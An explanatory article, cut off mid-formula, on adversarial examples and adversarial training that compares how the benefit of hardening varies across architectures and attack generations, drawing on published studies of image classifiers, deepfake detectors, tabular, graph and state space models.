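# How the benefits of adversarial training vary across network architectures and generations of attack

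## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and generations of attack

Adversarial training is a method of making a classifier harder to fool. A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, an email or a software file, to one of several classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that learn the task from labelled examples. An attacker can usually make such a network misclassify an input by altering it so slightly that a person sees no difference. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples, with their correct labels, to the training data. A network trained this way is called a hardened network.

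The same adversarial training procedure can sharply improve one architecture (the design of a network's layers and connections, as distinct from its learned weights) and do nothing for another. Gains against a current attack can also disappear when someone redesigns it. Most of the research concerns images, but the problem is older than image networks. By 2004, spammers were getting past filters by adding innocent words to their messages. The wider field is called adversarial machine learning, and Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out a vocabulary for it in *Adversarial Machine Learning* on behalf of NIST, the US standards agency.

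Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misclassify it, and found one for every image on every network they tried. On handwritten digits, a network was still right 51% of the time under random noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, while adversarial changes less than a tenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Adversarial examples made on one network also often fooled another that had different layers or had been trained on different images.

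### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier with 100 inputs is enough to show the effect. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs "yes" if the total (its score) is above zero. If each weight is either 0.1 or −0.1 and an example scores 0.5, the output can be changed to "no" by shifting every input by 0.06, downward where the weight is positive and upward where it is negative. Each shift lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.06 = 0.006, so all 100 together lower it by 0.6, to −0.1.

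If the directions were random, the shifts would mostly cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.06, a tenth as much, which is why random noise is much less effective than an attack.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the general rule that if each of *n* inputs may move by ε and the average weight has size *m*, the score can move by ε × *m* × *n*. The possible change in the score therefore grows with the number of inputs, even if ε stays the same. With 10,000 inputs and the same weights, a shift of just over 0.0005 per input would flip the decision. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same arithmetic to apply, because designers build them from nearly linear pieces to make them easier to train.

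### What the attacker may change

Any classifier fails if the attacker can replace the whole picture, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows, and may change, and by how much. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim.

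The perturbation budget, written ε, limits how much an attack may change an input, as measured by a chosen norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs, the L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and the L0 norm counts how many values changed. The alteration in the linear example measures 0.06 in L∞, 0.6 in L2, 6 in L1 and 100 in L0.

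Most work on images uses the L∞ norm. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let each colour value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The limit has to be small because, as they point out, an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half of its range can turn any image a uniform grey, leaving no correct answer. Norms suit some domains badly. An attacker who disguises malware doesn't care how many bytes change, only that the program still runs and does its harm.

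### One step or many

The two attacks that come up most often both use the network's gradients. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. These attacks keep the weights fixed and change the input to increase the loss, using the gradient to determine whether to raise or lower each pixel's value.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step of full size:

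$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* its correct label, θ the network's weights and *L* the loss. For a linear classifier, this is the alteration worked out above, and no other alteration within the budget raises the loss more. In a deep network, the gradient describes how the loss changes only near *x*, so a full step may end at a point that doesn't help the attacker.

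Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The step size is α, and Π is a projection that moves the input back to the nearest allowed point if a step leaves the allowed region. Under L∞, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. When training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point and took seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, so the search had room to change direction. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that PGD finds about the worst alteration that a gradient-based search can find. The evidence is decent, but they concede that it cannot rule out isolated points with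 higher loss.

In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) attacked five detectors of synthetic faces with an L∞ budget of 9/255. Single-step FGSM succeeded 71.7% of the time and four-step PGD 99.6%.

### What the attacker knows

Those two figures come from white-box attacks, in which the attacker uses the target network's own weights and gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the examples on a different network, the surrogate, and uses them against the target. When Serrano and colleagues transferred examples from one detector to detectors with other architectures, multi-step PGD still succeeded 89.8% of the time and single-step FGSM 56.5%. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017), however, cites earlier experiments in which multi-step examples transferred less well than single-step ones.

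An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack built after the defender has completely specified the defence, and limited only by the threat model. White-box access alone doesn't make an attack adaptive, because an attacker who has all the weights might still run a stock attack that the defence happens to block. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues argue that no automatic procedure is enough, and that someone has to tune the attack to each defence, starting with the choice of loss.

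Transfer attacks make architecture relevant, and most of the evidence concerns two families of image network. A convolutional network, such as AlexNet, VGG or ResNet, slides small filters across the image, so that each layer combines neighbouring regions into larger patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and, in each layer, updates every patch with information from all the others.

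### Adversarial training as a problem within a problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, looks for weights that make the loss small at the worst allowed alteration of each input:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

*S* is the set of alterations δ that the threat model permits, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice, PGD searches for a δ that raises the loss on each image in the batch, the trainer updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, and PGD then runs again on the new weights.

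The linear classifier's worst-case score is its ordinary score minus ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 0.5 − 0.06 × 10 = −0.1. If other weights gave the same ordinary score but their absolute values summed to 5, the worst-case score would be 0.5 − 0.06 × 5 = 0.2, and the attack would fail. Adversarial training therefore favours classifiers that produce the same scores with smaller total weight.

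A small enough inner maximum for an input guarantees that no allowed alteration of that input fools the network. But nobody computes the true maximum for a large network. Training uses only the alterations that a search finds, and many of the later problems arise because the search can miss alterations with a higher loss.

Early results were nevertheless encouraging. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an even mix of clean and FGSM-altered images of handwritten digits, and its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained with random noise of the same maximum size as a control, the error rates stayed at 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, about what one would expect if random shifts cancel out.

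### Fixed examples and fresh ones

"Trained on adversarial examples" can refer to two rather different procedures. In the formula above, the trainer makes new examples at every step, against the current network. Szegedy and colleagues did something close to this in 2013, with a pool of examples that they continually replaced. Making new examples at every step slows training. Seven PGD steps per update require seven additional gradient computations, so training takes roughly eight times as long.

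Making the adversarial examples once, before training, and adding them to the data takes less compute than generating them during training. Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *DUMB and DUMBer*, did this for most of the strategies they compared on AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11, using 80% clean images and 20% adversarial ones. Their FGSM and PGD strategies used ε = 0.2, about six times the CIFAR-10 budget if pixels run from 0 to 1, so budgets need checking before results are compared. One strategy, which they call "adaptive", makes its examples during training with a growing ε and is unrelated to adaptive attacks. Serrano and colleagues used the same 80/20 mix for their deepfake detectors.

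When adversarial examples come from an unchanging surrogate, they no longer target the latest state of the network in training, as *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO* (2022) points out. The paper studies transformers first trained on unlabelled images with a method called DINO.

Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2017 that a network trained on its own single-step examples can end up making FGSM produce only weak examples, so that it looks robust when it isn't. Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, adds examples made on other, already trained networks. The network being trained can't influence the strength of these examples. In the DINO study, a version of this method raised accuracy from 7.7% to 66% on examples made on a larger transformer. This result concerns transfer attacks. Mądry and colleagues objected that ensemble adversarial training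 doesn't help in the white-box case, where PGD still reliably finds adversarial examples for networks trained this way.

### First and second generations

A first-generation attack consists of adversarial examples made without reference to the hardened network, usually against the undefended one. A second-generation attack, made after the hardening, takes one of three forms.

The easiest option is to rerun the same search on the hardened network, with the same number of steps and the same budget. The network's weights have changed, so the search follows different gradients. An attacker can also keep the budget and search harder, with more steps, more random starts or a better loss. The usual tool for this is AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of attacks. Or the attacker can change the input in a different way, such as rotating the image or bounding the change in L2 norm when the training assumed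 L∞. A success of this last kind should be described carefully. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside the stated threat model can be important research, but doesn't break a defence whose stated claims don't cover it.

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show how much the generation of attack matters. The figures below are all for the same hardened network and budget.

| Where the adversarial examples come from | Images classified correctly |
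|---|---|
| No attack | 87.3% |
| 7-step PGD on an undefended copy | 86.0% |
| 7-step PGD on a separately hardened copy | 64.2% |
| 7-step PGD on the hardened network itself | 50.0% |
| 20-step PGD on the hardened network itself | 45.8% |

The network appears almost invulnerable to first-generation examples. Rerunning the same search on its own weights lowers its accuracy by 36 percentage points, and nearly tripling the number of steps lowers it by another four. Examples made on a separately hardened copy do more damage than first-generation examples but less than those made on the network's own weights. In that case the attacker has no access to the target but knows what kind of training it had. The state of the art is higher than 45.8%. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, a leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under the most damaging attack known for each,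 stood at 73.71%. That entry is a very large convolutional network trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images.

Rerunning an attack on an adversarially trained network doesn't always fool it more often than reusing old examples. In the digit experiment of Goodfellow and colleagues, new FGSM examples made on the adversarially trained network fooled it 17.9% of the time, while examples made on the original network fooled it 19.6% of the time. An attacker with full access to the target should do at least as well as one without it, so such a result is a reason to suspect that the attack's search for adversarial examples is weak.

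### Three measures

The percentages in the table are robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of correctly classified clean inputs that the attack turns into errors. If an attack never corrects a network's mistake, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times (1 − ASR), so the Mądry network has an ASR of about 1.5% on the examples from the undefended copy and 47.5% under 20-step PGD. Definitions vary a little. Serrano and colleagues describe ASR as the share of all attacked samples that the detector gets wrong, which would count ordinary errors as successful attacks.

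The attack mitigation rate (AMR), which Marchiori and colleagues introduced, compares the ASR before and after hardening:

$$\mathrm{AMR} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}}$$

If hardening cuts the ASR from 80% to 20%, the AMR is (80 − 20)/80 = 75%. If the ASR rises from 4% to 8%, the AMR is (4 − 8)/4 = −100%, although the change adds only four errors per hundred inputs. AMR can't exceed 100% but has no fixed lower limit. Marchiori and colleagues cut it off at −100%, so a rise from 4% to 40% would also appear as −100% in their results. Of all the negative AMRs they recorded, 72.53% involved attacks from their weakest class, which had an ASR of at most 20% before hardening.

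Averages of AMR can mislead in the other direction. When Serrano and colleagues tested detectors on faces from a different dataset, with adversarial examples made on the same architecture, training on PGD examples raised the average ASR from 53% to 58.4%, but they report an average AMR of +10.3%. Both can be true if the AMR is an average of separate ratios. For example, if the ASR falls from 10% to 2% on one detector and rises from 80% to 100% on another, the average ASR rises by six points while the average AMR is +27.5%.

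AMR also does not reflect any loss of accuracy on clean inputs. Adversarial training reduced that accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3% for the larger CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. AMR also depends on which attack is used to measure the ASR. Both Marchiori and colleagues and Serrano and colleagues made their gradient-based test examples on networks without adversarial training. In the case each study labels "white-box", the attacker and defender share a dataset and an architecture, but the attacker never sees the adversarially trained network's weights. Their AMRs therefore measure resistance to first-generation attacks and should be compared with the 86.0% in the table above, not the 45.8%.

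## How much the gain differs between architectures

A fair comparison requires giving each architecture the same adversarial training and then the same attacks. Experiments that do this find very large differences. But the ranking often changes with the dataset, the training method or the attack, so it is rarely safe to say that one architecture benefits more than another in general.

### Three convolutional networks

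In their DUMBer experiments, Marchiori and colleagues trained AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11 to tell bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they collected one set of images through Google and another through Bing, and used four class balances in the training data, from 50/50 to 20/80. They compared ordinary training with nine kinds of hardening, a few of which relied on simple edits such as image noise. These combinations produced 240 target networks per task.

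Marchiori and colleagues used 13 attacks. Seven search for a damaging alteration to an image, and the other six make simple edits, such as blurring the image or inverting its colours. The researchers ran the first seven on 24 undefended source networks per task, one for each combination of image set, architecture and balance, and then tested the altered images on all 240 targets. The experiment involved about 130,000 evaluations.

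Hardening backfired in 20.53% of assessments, where the AMR was negative and averaged −35.89%. Most of these failures involved attacks that had rarely worked on the undefended network, so a large negative AMR could mean few additional errors. Against the weakest class of attack, the average negative AMR was −43.13%. If such an attack fooled the undefended network 10% of the time, this means about four more errors per hundred images. Against the strongest class, the average was −2.72%, or two to three more errors per hundred.

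DUMBer doesn't break AMR down by target architecture, even in its appendix, so we can't tell whether AlexNet gains more than VGG11. It does show how much it matters whether the attacker's source network shares the target's architecture, but the published figures need converting first. Each figure is the share of all failures that fell into one combination of matches and mismatches. Marchiori and colleagues call these shares failure rates, but they can't be read as rates because some combinations contain six times as many source networks as others.

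Each target faces 24 source networks, and 8 of them share its architecture. Those 8 account for 18.67% of the failures. With an overall failure rate of 20.53%, the rate for matching architectures is

$$\frac{0.1867 \times 20.53\%}{8/24} \approx 11.5\%$$

and the same calculation for the other 16 gives 25.0%. The table does this for every combination.

| Architecture | Image set | Class balance | Source networks per target | Share of all failures | Implied failure rate |
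|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | same | 1 | 1.61% | 8% |
| same | same | different | 3 | 7.45% | 12% |
| same | different | same | 1 | 2.17% | 11% |
| same | different | different | 3 | 7.44% | 12% |
| different | same | same | 2 | 10.84% | 27% |
| different | same | different | 6 | 32.00% | 26% |
| different | different | same | 2 | 9.79% | 24% |
| different | different | different | 6 | 28.70% | 24% |

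Hardening fails roughly twice as often against a source with a different architecture, while a different image set or class balance hardly changes the failure rate. It fails slightly more often when only the architecture differs than when everything does.

The conversion assumes that the overall rate and the shares cover the same evaluations, which isn't certain. The breakdown of failures by attack includes only the seven search-based attacks, while the overall rate of 20.53% may also include the simple edits, which make up about 7% of the evaluations. Even if every evaluation of a simple edit was a failure, the two rates would be about 8% and 18%, and the ratio between them would still be 2.2.

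Some of the doubling is probably an artefact of the AMR. Adversarial examples transfer less well between architectures, so the ASR before hardening is lower, and a few extra errors can make the AMR strongly negative. Marchiori and colleagues looked separately at attacks that had succeeded more than 40% of the time before hardening, and found that hardening still worked best when the architectures matched.

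The training strategy mattered about as much as the match. Failure rates ranged from 14% for curriculum training, which generates FGSM examples with a growing ε, to 27% for plain FGSM training. These rates come from the same conversion as before, which works here because each of the nine kinds of hardening accounts for the same number of assessments.

DUMBer reports each architecture's performance on clean inputs as an F1 score, which combines the share of a class's members that the network finds with the share of its identifications that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. Eight of the nine kinds of hardening changed the average F1 of every architecture on every task by at most 0.01. The exception was Ensemble, which trains on both FGSM and PGD examples.

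| Task | AlexNet | ResNet18 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bikes and motorbikes | 0.976 → 0.892 | 0.986 → 0.987 | 0.985 → 0.987 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.953 → 0.933 | 0.978 → 0.938 | 0.982 → 0.939 |
| Men and women | 0.858 → 0.825 | 0.921 → 0.871 | 0.925 → 0.831 |

On bikes and motorbikes, the same training hurt AlexNet and left the other two about the same. AlexNet lost the least on the other two tasks, so this result doesn't show that the oldest of the three designs generally copes badly with this kind of training. Each figure is also an average over eight networks, so a single network that failed to train could account for the drop from 0.976 to 0.892.

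### Five deepfake detectors

Serrano and colleagues applied the same method to five detectors of synthetic faces and broke down some of the results by detector. Xception is a general-purpose convolutional network. SRM adds filters that pick out high-frequency noise, and SPSL checks the image's frequency spectrum for distortions. RECCE learns to reconstruct the face as well as classify it, and UCF is designed to separate traces of forgery from the content of the picture. The detectors differ in what they learn as well as in their layers, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences.

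Besides FGSM and PGD, Serrano and colleagues used FPBA, an attack that alters both the pixels and the frequency spectrum. Every hardened detector resisted the attack it was trained on almost perfectly, with ASRs of at most 6.7% and mostly below 0.5%. The detectors differed much more when tested with other attacks. The table gives the ASR after hardening for examples made on an undefended detector of the same architecture.

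| Trained on | Attacked with | Xception | UCF | SPSL | SRM | RECCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | PGD | 53.8% | 51.8% | 67.6% | 7.9% | 72.0% |
| FPBA | PGD | 38.7% | 66.0% | 42.9% | 64.1% | 50.0% |
| PGD | FGSM | 7.0% | 24.1% | 42.7% | 40.2% | 41.4% |
| PGD | FPBA | 10.9% | 37.9% | 35.7% | 28.7% | 34.4% |

The first row allows a closely matched comparison between SRM and RECCE. Before hardening, PGD succeeded 99.6% of the time on average over the five detectors, so its ASR on each must have been at least 98%. After identical FGSM training, its ASR was 7.9% on SRM and 72.0% on RECCE, which gives AMRs of about 92% and 27%.

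SRM is not necessarily a good detector to harden. After training on FPBA examples, PGD still fooled it 64.1% of the time, more often than it fooled Xception, SPSL or RECCE. After training on PGD examples, Xception did best against both other attacks. Even after the most varied training, which used all three attacks and examples made on all five architectures, FPBA had a success rate of 21.4% on SPSL and FGSM had one of 19.4% on SRM. All the other rates were below 10%.

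As in DUMBer, training a detector on adversarial examples from its own architecture protected it less well against examples from others. Training on all three attacks cut the average ASR to 1.1% when the test examples came from the same architecture and to 20.1% when they came from a different one. Adding training examples from the other architectures lowered the cross-architecture ASR to 6.2% but raised the same-architecture ASR to 5.2%.

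Changing the dataset did more damage. Serrano and colleagues trained every detector on FaceForensics++, which has four kinds of face manipulation, and also tested them on Celeb-DF-V2, which uses a different face-swapping method. The figures below are for examples from the same architecture, averaged over detectors and attacks. The "AMR from average ASRs" is calculated from the ASR columns, and the reported AMR is Serrano and colleagues' own figure.

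| Trained on | ASR, original dataset | Reported AMR, original dataset | ASR, other dataset | AMR from average ASRs, other dataset | Reported AMR, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial examples | 85.7% | – | 53.0% | – | – |
| PGD | 20.2% | +79.7% | 58.4% | −10% | +10.3% |
| FGSM | 31.5% | +56.1% | 66.1% | −25% | −36.6% |
| FPBA | 28.6% | +66.6% | 47.5% | +10% | −4.4% |

All three kinds of training helped greatly on the original dataset. On the new dataset, FGSM training made the detectors clearly easier to fool. PGD training produced the mismatch already described, with a higher average ASR but a positive average AMR. FPBA training lowered the average ASR by more than five points, but the average AMR was negative. Both averages are valid, but a defender who wants to know how many fakes will get through should look at the ASR. Serrano and colleagues break down the results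 by detector only for the original dataset, so readers can't check which detectors got worse on the new one.

The new dataset is also harder without any attack. The undefended detectors had an AUC of 95.4% on the original dataset and 79.8% on the new one. (AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real image, so 50% is guessing.) If the ASR counts ordinary mistakes, as Serrano and colleagues' definition implies, a good part of the 53% comes from mistakes the detectors would have made without an attack.

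DUMBer and the deepfake study also share the larger limitation of testing only first-generation attacks. A real attacker could at least use a hardened surrogate. Awad, Akrm and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, compared 36 convolutional networks and vision transformers and found that examples made on hardened networks transfer better than examples made on undefended ones, most of all to other hardened networks. DUMBer and the deepfake study therefore probably overestimate protection, possibly by different amounts for different architectures.

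### Twenty architectures with one recipe

The gain also varies widely between architectures when the hardened networks themselves are attacked. In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 with the same PGD procedure, L∞ budget (8/255), optimiser and number of epochs. They attacked each trained network under three norms. Undefended networks usually score close to zero under such attacks, so robust accuracy after training is a fair estimate of the gain.

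Against AutoAttack with the L∞ budget used in training, robust accuracy ranged from 28.0% to 45.8%, and the four most accurate networks were convolutional. Under L1 attacks the range was 9.3% to 46.1%, and most of the convolutional networks were near the bottom. Liu and colleagues' overall measure is worst-case accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack they tried. It ranged from 8.8% to 33.5%.

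| Architecture | Parameters (millions) | AutoAttack, L∞ | PGD, L1 | Every attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 23.5 | 45.4% | 15.9% | 14.3% |
| ViTAE | 23.2 | 33.2% | 40.0% | 28.1% |
| ResNeXt | 9.1 | 42.7% | 13.6% | 12.2% |
| ViT | 9.8 | 38.0% | 39.3% | 29.2% |
| DenseNet | 1.1 | 44.0% | 21.9% | 19.5% |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.7 | 31.8% | 36.5% | 27.4% |
| PVTv2 | 12.4 | 38.2% | 46.1% | 33.5% |
| CvT | 19.5 | 33.7% | 9.3% | 8.8% |

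The first six rows are three pairs of similarly sized networks, so size can't explain the differences within each pair. In all three, the convolutional network does better under the norm used in training and much worse under L1. ResNet leads ViTAE by 12 points under the usual L∞ attack alone, but ViTAE leads by 14 when every attack is included.

Liu and colleagues conclude that transformers often generalise better to attacks they weren't trained on. Many transformers in their table fit this conclusion, but there are large exceptions. CvT, which combines a transformer with convolutions, ranked last of the 20 architectures. VGG, a plain convolutional design from 2014, finished slightly ahead of the Swin Transformer. MLP-Mixer beat DenseNet with neither convolutions nor attention, the operation a transformer uses to update each image patch from the others.

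The price in clean accuracy was just as uneven. Hardening cost WideResNet 6.9 percentage points (96.5% to 89.5%) and MLP-Mixer 20.6 (83.4% to 62.9%).

A shared recipe treats every network the same, but it may suit some architectures better than others. If so, the experiment measures how well each architecture tolerates those particular settings. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with another training method, TRADES, and reached similar conclusions. TRADES adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty for giving different predictions on the clean and altered versions.

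### Networks with pretraining

People now usually adapt an image network that was pretrained on a large collection of images, rather than train one from scratch. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) studies this approach using 40 pretrained networks, six small datasets, two adversarial training methods and three adaptation procedures, for a total of 1,440 configurations. Unlike the study by Liu and colleagues, it tuned the training settings separately for each configuration, within a fixed compute limit.

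Adversarial training used L∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. The tests covered clean images, AutoAttack under L∞, L2 and L1, and common corruptions such as noise, blur and snow. The guide's score is the sum of accuracies over six datasets and these five conditions, so dividing it by 30 gives the average accuracy. When the whole network was retrained for 50 epochs, this average ranged from 9% to 66%.

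The networks below all have 25 to 30 million parameters and were pretrained on the same labelled dataset, ImageNet-1k. "Classic" adversarial training is the method of Mądry and colleagues, which computes the loss only on adversarially altered images.

| Architecture | Type | Average accuracy, TRADES | Average accuracy, classic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-tiny | convolutional | 52.0% | 47.3% |
| CoAtNet-0 | hybrid | 44.0% | 24.5% |
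| Swin-tiny | transformer | 33.3% | 34.4% |
| ViT-small | transformer | 30.5% | 9.1% |
| ResNet50 | convolutional | 29.6% | 26.3% |
| DeiT-small | transformer | 22.9% | 28.0% |

Switching from classic training to TRADES raised ViT-small by 21 points and ResNet50 by 3, but lowered DeiT-small by 5. Among the smaller networks, CoaT-tiny, another hybrid, rose from 20% to 53%, which moved it from well behind ResNet50 to far ahead of it. So when a study finds that adversarial training "doesn't work" on some architecture, the result may depend on which adversarial training method it used.

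Pretraining also matters a lot. With TRADES, versions of ViT-base that differed only in their pretraining averaged between 18% and 51%. For ConvNeXt-base, the range was 49% to 66%. The architectures seem to differ here, since the worst ConvNeXt-base scored almost as high as the best ViT-base, but a study that compared one version of each could have found a gap of almost any size up to 48 points.

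A study that stopped training early could rank the networks differently. The best configuration overall, a ConvNeXt-base trained with TRADES, averaged 66% after 50 passes through the training data and 19% after five. After five passes, networks that had already undergone adversarial training during pretraining took the top four places in the guide's ranking.

The guide found convolutional networks best on all six datasets. This and the apparently conflicting result from Liu and colleagues can both be right, because the two comparisons differ in many ways. Liu and colleagues trained from scratch on tiny images, with twice the L∞ budget and no ConvNeXt. The guide's averages also include clean images and ordinary corruptions, which involve no attack. Older convolutional designs still did poorly in the guide's comparison, as ResNet50's place in the table shows. Both studies found that some hybrids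 do well. CoAtNet came second in Liu and colleagues' comparison, and larger versions of it came second and third in the guide's.

The guide has no control group without adversarial training. Its results can therefore show which adversarially trained network is best, which is what a practitioner wants to know, but not how much of that network's performance came from the training method.

### Tables, graphs and pixel sequences

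The clearest before-and-after comparisons come from outside mainstream image recognition. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) hardened five networks for tabular data, such as loan applications. They attacked the networks before and after hardening, combining gradient search with a genetic algorithm, which evolves alterations by selection. The alterations had to preserve known relationships between the fields of a record, since a system would otherwise reject the input as invalid. The table gives accuracy before and after hardening.

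| Architecture | Credit scoring, clean | Credit scoring, attacked | Phishing links, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% → 73.9% | 7.9% → 70.3% | 8.9% → 56.7% |
| RLN | 68.3% → 69.5% | 0.0% → 63.0% | 10.8% → 56.2% |
| VIME | 67.0% → 65.5% | 2.4% → 10.4% | 49.5% → 69.8% |
| STG | 66.4% → 15.6% | 53.6% → 12.1% | 58.0% → 90.0% |
| TabNet | 67.4% → 0.0% | 0.4% → 0.0% | 11.0% → 91.8% |

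On credit scoring, the same adversarial training took TabTransformer from almost no robustness to 70.3% robust accuracy and slightly improved its performance on clean data. VIME started out about as weak but gained only eight points. STG was by far the most robust of the five before adversarial training and lost most of that robustness afterward. Simonetto and colleagues write that adversarial training improved robust accuracy in all cases, but their own figures for STG contradict this.

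VIME learned the task but stayed easy to fool, whereas the clean accuracy of STG and TabNet also collapsed, so their training itself went wrong. A two-class classifier is very unlikely to score 0% over both classes, so the accuracy presumably counts only the class that an attacker wants to disguise, and the adversarially trained TabNet put every such case in the other class.

On phishing links, though, TabNet was the most robust architecture at 91.8%, followed by STG at 90.0%. TabNet's gain of 81 points is the largest in the comparison. Anyone who had tested only on credit scoring would have ruled out both architectures.

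The gain also differs between graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, using each node's own features and those of its neighbours. The attacker adds or removes links. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) compared GCN, which combines neighbours by a fixed rule, with GPRGNN, which learns how much weight to give to neighbours at each distance. On one citation network, adversarial training cut GPRGNN's loss of accuracy under attack to about a quarter. GCN gained much less, which Gosch and colleagues attribute to its limited ability to adjust how it combines neighbours.

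Gosch and colleagues also found that earlier measurements of such gains were unreliable. Previous studies had included the unaltered test nodes in training, together with labels guessed by an earlier network. Most of GCN's apparent gain came from those guessed labels, and adversarial training without them could even reduce its robustness. GPRGNN, which is more flexible, was better at exploiting the flaw and reached almost perfect robustness by memorising the answers, so the test exaggerated its advantage. The researchers therefore compared the architectures on nodes that the networks had never seen.

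*Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader divide, between vision models and two kinds of language model. Vision models gain robustness but become less accurate on new clean data. Encoder models, a design common in text classification, gain little robustness and lose little accuracy. Decoder models, the design behind chatbots, gain robustness when the training alters their internal activations at several layers instead of the input. That is a different procedure, so the result doesn't show that decoders would benefit more than encoders from the same training.

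State space models read a sequence one element at a time and keep a running summary of what they have read. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024) gave five variants images as long sequences of pixels and adversarially trained them with TRADES. On handwritten digits, all five had less than 0.3% accuracy under AutoAttack before adversarial training. Afterwards, S4 had 89.0% and Mamba 53.0%, while Mega, which adds attention, had 11.1%, about what a network would get by answering with the same digit every time.

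S4 and Mega both scored 99.1% under ten-step PGD, so testing with only that weaker attack would have hidden the difference between them. Mega can still benefit from adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the same method raised its accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.8% to 37.5%, the best result of the five, while S4 reached 30.6%.

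## Why the same training hardens one network and not another

An architecture can interfere with either half of adversarial training, the search for a damaging alteration or the weight update that follows. The search goes wrong if the network's gradients lead it in poor directions, and the update goes wrong if the network is too simple to resist the alterations or if training never finds the weights that would. Researchers have traced differences between networks to their size, activation functions, input layers and use of attention. The training recipe often matters more than any of these, and its effects are easy to mistake for the architecture's.

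### Capacity

Adversarial training needs a boundary that puts each training point on the correct side, as ordinary training does, along with every allowed alteration of that point. Under L∞, these alterations fill a small box around the point. Suppose two cats are at (0, 0) and (4, 4) and a dog is at (2, 1). A straight line can separate the cats from the dog, but no line that does so stays more than 0.25 away from all three points in L∞. If the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.3, every straight line misclassifies some altered point. A bent boundary can still separate the three boxes because they are far apart.

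Mądry and colleagues tested networks of different sizes on handwritten digits. They started with a tiny convolutional network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. The smallest networks could learn the digits from clean images, but when trained on PGD examples with a budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, they assigned every image to the same class. This is a reasonable result for a network that can't represent the bent boundary, because no attack can change a constant answer.

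In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) read the transition off this experiment's plot. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10%, chance for ten digits, to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at around three million.

Bubeck and Sellke also proved a lower bound on the size that robustness requires. They measure robustness by the network's Lipschitz constant, the most that its output can change per unit of distance moved by the input. If a network outputs +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, an attacker has to move the output by 1 to reach the boundary. With a Lipschitz constant of 1 this takes an alteration of at least 1 in L2, and with a constant of 10 an alteration of 0.1 might be enough. For a network with *p* parameters that fits *n* training examples with *d* input values each, the bound is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

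$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

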